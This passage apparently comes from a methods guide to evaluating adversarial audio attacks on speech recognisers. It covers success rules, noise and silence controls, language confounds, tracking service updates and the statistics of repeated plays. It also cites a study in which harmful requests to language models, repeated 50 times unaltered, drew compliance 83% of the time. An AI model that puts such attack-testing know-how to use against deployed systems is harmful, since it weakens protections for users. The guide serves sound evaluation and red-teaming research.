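The team should also decide whether its claim covers only the recordings it tested or similar recordings too. According to *New Report*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The wider claim needs a wider interval, because other questions might have given a different result. An open recogniser running on the team's own computer transcribes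 the same 100 files almost identically every time, so the team can be fairly sure of the success rate on those files, but less sure of the rate on recordings it did not test.

The claim also determines whether the team should reuse a finished attack or rebuild it. If the team rebuilds it, each condition needs the same loudness limit and the same number of search steps, queries and training recordings. Otherwise the gap may only reflect how hard the team searched in each condition. The team should also build several attack signals per condition, because how well a signal works can depend on the search's random starting point.

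### The success criterion and the number of attempts

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined published comparisons of methods for getting language models to comply with harmful requests. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. But the older method had only one attempt at each request, while the new method had 392 and the paper scored the most promising answer.

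Unaltered requests can succeed almost as often as an attack if they are repeated enough times. In an earlier comparison of attacks, one Llama 2 model complied with 31% of unaltered requests when asked once, and the best attack reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each, with settings that made the answers more varied, and 83% succeeded at least once. An evaluation should therefore give clean audio as many attempts as it gives the attack.

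The team also needs a rule for counting queries that return no usable transcript. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) reports that the number of such failures varied significantly across seven recognisers. Suppose a service rejects 20 of 100 files and the attack works on 60 of the other 80. The success rate is 60% if rejections count as failures, 75% if the team leaves them out, and 80% if any disruption counts as success.

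A judge's errors can create a gap even if its overall accuracy is the same in every condition. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed successes on the other. People should therefore check a sample of answers from every condition and count the two kinds of error separately.

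### Controls in every condition

In every condition, the evaluation needs to test clean audio and audio with random noise as loud as the perturbation, because random noise alone may do more harm in some conditions than in others.

| Condition | Clean WER | With random noise | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 5% | 8% | 65% |
| Room 2 | 15% | 35% | 70% |

Compared with clean audio, the attack added 60 points in the first room and 55 in the second, a gap of 5. Compared with equally loud noise, it added 57 and 35, a gap of 22. The gap widens because noise alone added 20 points in the second room but only 3 in the first. A time-reversed copy of the perturbation is a stricter control than ordinary hiss because it matches the perturbation's overall mix of frequencies as well as its loudness.

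If an attack adds a segment before the speech, the team should also test silence of the same length. In *mu-bench*, a benchmark of commercial transcription services, Li and Ray (2026) put one or three seconds of silence before short phone recordings. This changed 18% to 38% of the transcripts, depending on the service, but changed the share with a serious error by at most 2.1 percentage points. An attack that merely changes some transcripts may therefore do no more than silence would.

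Li and Ray sent the padded and unpadded files back to back in random order. Random order matters even more with real playback, because otherwise a fan that starts up in the afternoon could affect only one language.

### One factor at a time or all combinations

Changing one factor at a time is the cheapest plan, but it assumes that the effects add up. Suppose an attack had these success rates:

| Language | Room 1 | Room 2 |
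|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 80% |
| German | 80% | 30% |

A team that starts with English in room 1, at a 90% success rate, and changes one factor at a time would see the rate fall by 10 points for German and by 10 points for room 2. It would then expect 70% for German in room 2, where the true rate is 30%. Testing that fourth combination would reveal the interaction between language and room. If the claim concerns a single change, three other well-chosen controls may be more useful than the fourth combination.

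### Separating language from recording quality

Two test sets can differ in content as well as language. All six services that Li and Ray tested in batch mode made serious errors most often in Mandarin. But half of the Mandarin recordings contained names, codes or other details in which a single wrong character counts as serious, compared with 29% of the English ones. On the remaining recordings, the services did worse in Vietnamese (31%) than in Mandarin (27%).

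Parallel sentences, like those in FLEURS, reduce this problem, but different people recorded them with different equipment. In a stronger design, bilingual speakers read each sentence in both languages, in one session with one microphone. The difference between a speaker's results in the two languages then owes little to voice or equipment. Each language should be the first language of half the speakers, so that foreign accents do not affect only one language.

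The team should also compare sentences of similar duration and set all speech to the same level before adding the attack.

If the recogniser makes more errors on clean German than on clean English, the team can also compare subsets with equal clean error rates. They should select these subsets using a different recogniser, because recordings that the target recogniser happened to transcribe well may be transcribed less accurately as soon as anything changes. Matching can also hide a real cause, since an attack may work better in German because recognition is weaker there. The team should therefore report both matched and unmatched results.

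Scoring needs the same care because Whisper's widely used text normaliser, which removes harmless formatting differences before scoring, has detailed rules for English but only basic ones for other languages. In Li and Ray's data, it left many correct Mandarin transcripts looking wrong because one version had digits where the other had words.

When an attack tries to make the system transcribe a chosen sentence, the target sentences should be comparable too. Olivier and Raj gave each recording whichever of three targets was closest in length to its true transcript.

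### Separating a system update from chance

An evaluator who wants to know whether an attack still works after an update should keep every audio file, including those that failed in the first test. Retesting only the files that worked, as in the retest of ALIF, can show which files stopped working but not which ones started to work later.

Total accuracy can hide changes in a service's individual answers. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same recordings of spoken digits to three commercial services in different years. IBM's accuracy rose by 4% between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6% of its answers changed. An earlier study, *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), found that IBM's accuracy on another set of spoken digits fell by 7%, partly because the service mistook more "fours" for "fives".

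The next step is to send each file at least twice on the same day. When Li and Ray did this, Google, Microsoft and Deepgram changed at most 0.3% of their transcripts, while OpenAI's service changed 45%. So if 45% of OpenAI's transcripts changed after three months, that alone would not be evidence of an update, but a change in even 5% of Google's would suggest one.

Comparing responses to two requests sent seconds apart may still understate ordinary variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on randomness in language models, explains that a service may process the same request differently depending on which other users' requests it is handling at the time. The paper also notes that OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint" field to help users track changes. Evaluators should repeat queries at different times of day and save any such identifier with every response.

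A product name doesn't reliably identify which version of a model was tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated an audit of language models that chose which start-ups to fund. Of the four models audited in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of what it was. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response.

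How the audio is sent also matters. Li and Ray found that Microsoft's live and file-based services gave different transcripts for 70% of recordings, although their average error differed by only 2 points.

Testing an unchanged open model alongside the commercial service helps rule out other causes. If only the service's results change, a damaged file or a new scoring script is an unlikely explanation. The team should run the open model on its own computer, because a copy hosted by another company may change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted language models over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models hosted by other companies.

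For over-the-air tests, the team should save the microphone recordings from the first date. Resending them to the service on the second date tests the service with identical sound. Playing the attack again and giving the new recording to the open model tests whether the room or equipment has changed.

Frequent checks narrow down the date of an update, but they can be expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites a project that ran daily benchmarks on five services and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. A weekly check of 20 files, with the full set every few months, would be a reasonable compromise, although the small checks will miss small changes.

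### Intervals and sample sizes

For a success rate p from n independent trials, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This formula gave the earlier interval of about 49% to 97% for six successes in seven trials. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 60% to 112%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. For ten successes in ten trials, the simpler formula gives 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

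Before the experiment, the team can calculate how many trials it needs to tell two success rates apart:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here m is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For rates of 90% and 80%, n is about 199 independent trials per condition. Detecting an interaction of 10 points at similar rates takes about 400 trials in each of four conditions, or four times as many in total. Many published tests are much too small for this.

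Testing the same recordings in both conditions can reduce the number. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows, the uncertainty of a difference shrinks when the same items tend to be easy or hard in both conditions:

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates, and r is the correlation between their results. With equal standard errors and r = 0.5, the variance (SE²) halves, so roughly 100 recordings tested in both conditions would do the work of 199 in each. (Miller's own example with r = 0.5 gives a reduction of only a third, but his formula gives a half.)

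### Repeated plays and mixed models

Ten plays of one recording are not ten independent trials. They share a voice, a sentence and a perturbation, so if the first play works, the next probably will too. The usual correction is the design effect, for which *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (k − 1)

where k is the number of plays per recording and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of plays by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth. If recordings' chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, ρ is one third. The next table uses that value to show what it takes to match 199 independent trials.

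| Plays per recording | Design effect | Recordings needed | Total plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 199 | 199 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 133 | 266 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 80 | 800 |

The team needs at least 67 recordings, however many times it plays each one. Adding new recordings usually helps more than repeating the same ones, although a few repeats are useful for measuring how reliable each recording is.

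Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent makes results look too precise. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports a test with 15 tasks and five attempts at each. Intervals from randomly redrawing whole tasks, with all five attempts kept together, were typically about 1.5 times as wide as Wilson intervals over individual attempts.

Translations of the same sentence are also related. Miller analysed 2,500 mathematics questions, made up of 250 questions in several languages. The standard error of the average score was 1.62 points when he allowed for the relation between translations and 0.86 when he did not, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. When comparing languages, using the same sentences in each is an advantage because it allows paired tests.

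A mixed model handles several kinds of overlap at once. One version for this purpose is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × language + b₂ × distance + b₃ × language × distance + speaker + sentence + room

where p is the chance that a play succeeds, language is 0 for English and 1 for German, and distance is 0 for near and 1 for far. The logarithm keeps p between 0% and 100%. The numbers b₁ and b₂ describe the effects under study, and b₃ describes their interaction. The last three terms, called random effects, let each speaker, sentence and room be easier or harder to attack than average.

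If the attack succeeds on every play of one speaker's recordings, the model attributes much of that success to the speaker instead of treating each play as new evidence for the attack. If the team plays each recording more than once, it should add a term for each recording. If it built several attack signals, it should also add a term for each signal.

Speech researchers already use mixed-effects models. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) describes a model of recognition error counts that includes a random effect for the speaker. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) adds a random effect for the word and lets the effect of pronunciation vary between speakers. Analysts in defence testing use a random effect to allow for differences between days, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and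 Evaluation*.

Data from two rooms can't show much about rooms in general, whatever model is used. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that standard corrections need about 50 groups, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate may have a rate of 8% to 12%. A team with four rooms should estimate each room's effect separately and limit its claim to those four.

### Testing a fraction of the combinations

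The earlier example had 900 combinations of language, room, loudspeaker, distance and date. A fractional design tests a balanced subset. Suppose the team keeps all five languages but chooses two settings of everything else. That leaves 16 arrangements, and it can halve these:

| First date | Second date |
|---|---|
| Room 1, loudspeaker A, near | Room 2, loudspeaker A, near |
| Room 2, loudspeaker B, near | Room 1, loudspeaker B, near |
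| Room 2, loudspeaker A, far | Room 1, loudspeaker A, far |
| Room 1, loudspeaker B, far | Room 2, loudspeaker B, far |

Each date has eight arrangements, with two in each room, two with each loudspeaker and two at each distance. Playing all five languages in every arrangement gives 40 combinations. At 15 minutes per arrangement, setup takes 2 hours instead of 45. With 100 five-second files per combination, playing the attack takes about 5.6 hours, or 17 hours if clean audio and random noise are played as well.

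This design can show whether the room affects some languages more than others. It cannot separate an interaction between room and loudspeaker from one between distance and date, because both would produce the same pattern in these eight arrangements. The same applies to room and distance versus loudspeaker and date, and to loudspeaker and distance versus room and date. If interactions with the date are small, the team can attribute each pattern to the interaction that doesn't involve the date. That assumption fails if, for example, an update improved the system's handling of distant speech.

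Cutting further is riskier. In the invented example with English, German and two rooms, suppose the team also compares two equally good loudspeakers. To save time, it tests only four of the eight combinations, using loudspeaker B for English in room 1 and German in room 2, and loudspeaker A for the other two language-room pairs. Loudspeaker B averages 60% (from 90% and 30%) and loudspeaker A averages 80%. The apparent 20-point difference comes entirely from the interaction between language and room.

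Testing only two settings per factor also cannot show whether the effect rises or falls between them. An attack that works well at 15 centimetres and 2 metres but poorly at 1 metre would appear unaffected by distance if tested only at the nearest and farthest points. A small fractional test is therefore best as a first step, leaving the remaining time for complete tests of the factors that seem to matter.

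### Existing guidance and benchmarks

Published guidance covers parts of this design, mostly for text models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes voluntary NIST practices for three stages: choosing the objective and benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The UK's AI Security Institute offers HiBayES, a framework for analysing evaluations whose data have several levels, such as repeated answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library that calculates intervals for paired and repeated results.

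Shah and colleagues provide scripts that add noise, simulated rooms and other changes to recordings in any language. Olivier and Raj released code that runs the same attacks on several recognisers. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* supplies 800 hours of attacks on speaker verifiers, covering eight models, four attack methods, three playback devices and three recording devices. Li and Ray's benchmark has real phone speech in five languages, but no attacks. A team studying language, playback and updates together would have to combine these resources and collect some of its own data.

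### Reporting checklist

Chen and colleagues, in their survey of speech recogniser security, describe attacks by their goal, the attacker's knowledge of the system, digital or physical delivery, whether one signal works on any recording, loudness and what listeners notice. A report on a generalisation gap should give those properties and the following:

- the claim, and whether it covers only the tested recordings or similar speech in general
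- whether the attack was reused or rebuilt, with the number of signals, search steps and queries
- the exact success rule, the number of attempts, and the success rate per attempt
- results for clean audio and equally loud noise in every condition, and for ordinary spoken commands if the attack imitates one
- the number of failed queries and how they count
- the source of the sentences, the speakers' first languages, and the length, loudness and clean error of the speech in each language
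- the unit of error (words or characters) and the text normaliser
- for playback, the room's size and reverberation time, the devices, distance, volume and background noise
- the system's version identifier, settings and route of access, with the date and time of each query
- the judge's version, and its missed cases and false alarms in each condition
- the numbers of speakers, sentences, recordings, rooms and plays, and how the intervals allow for repeated use
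- the combinations left out, and the interactions that the design cannot separate
- the result of every single play, so that others can recalculate the gap under a different rule
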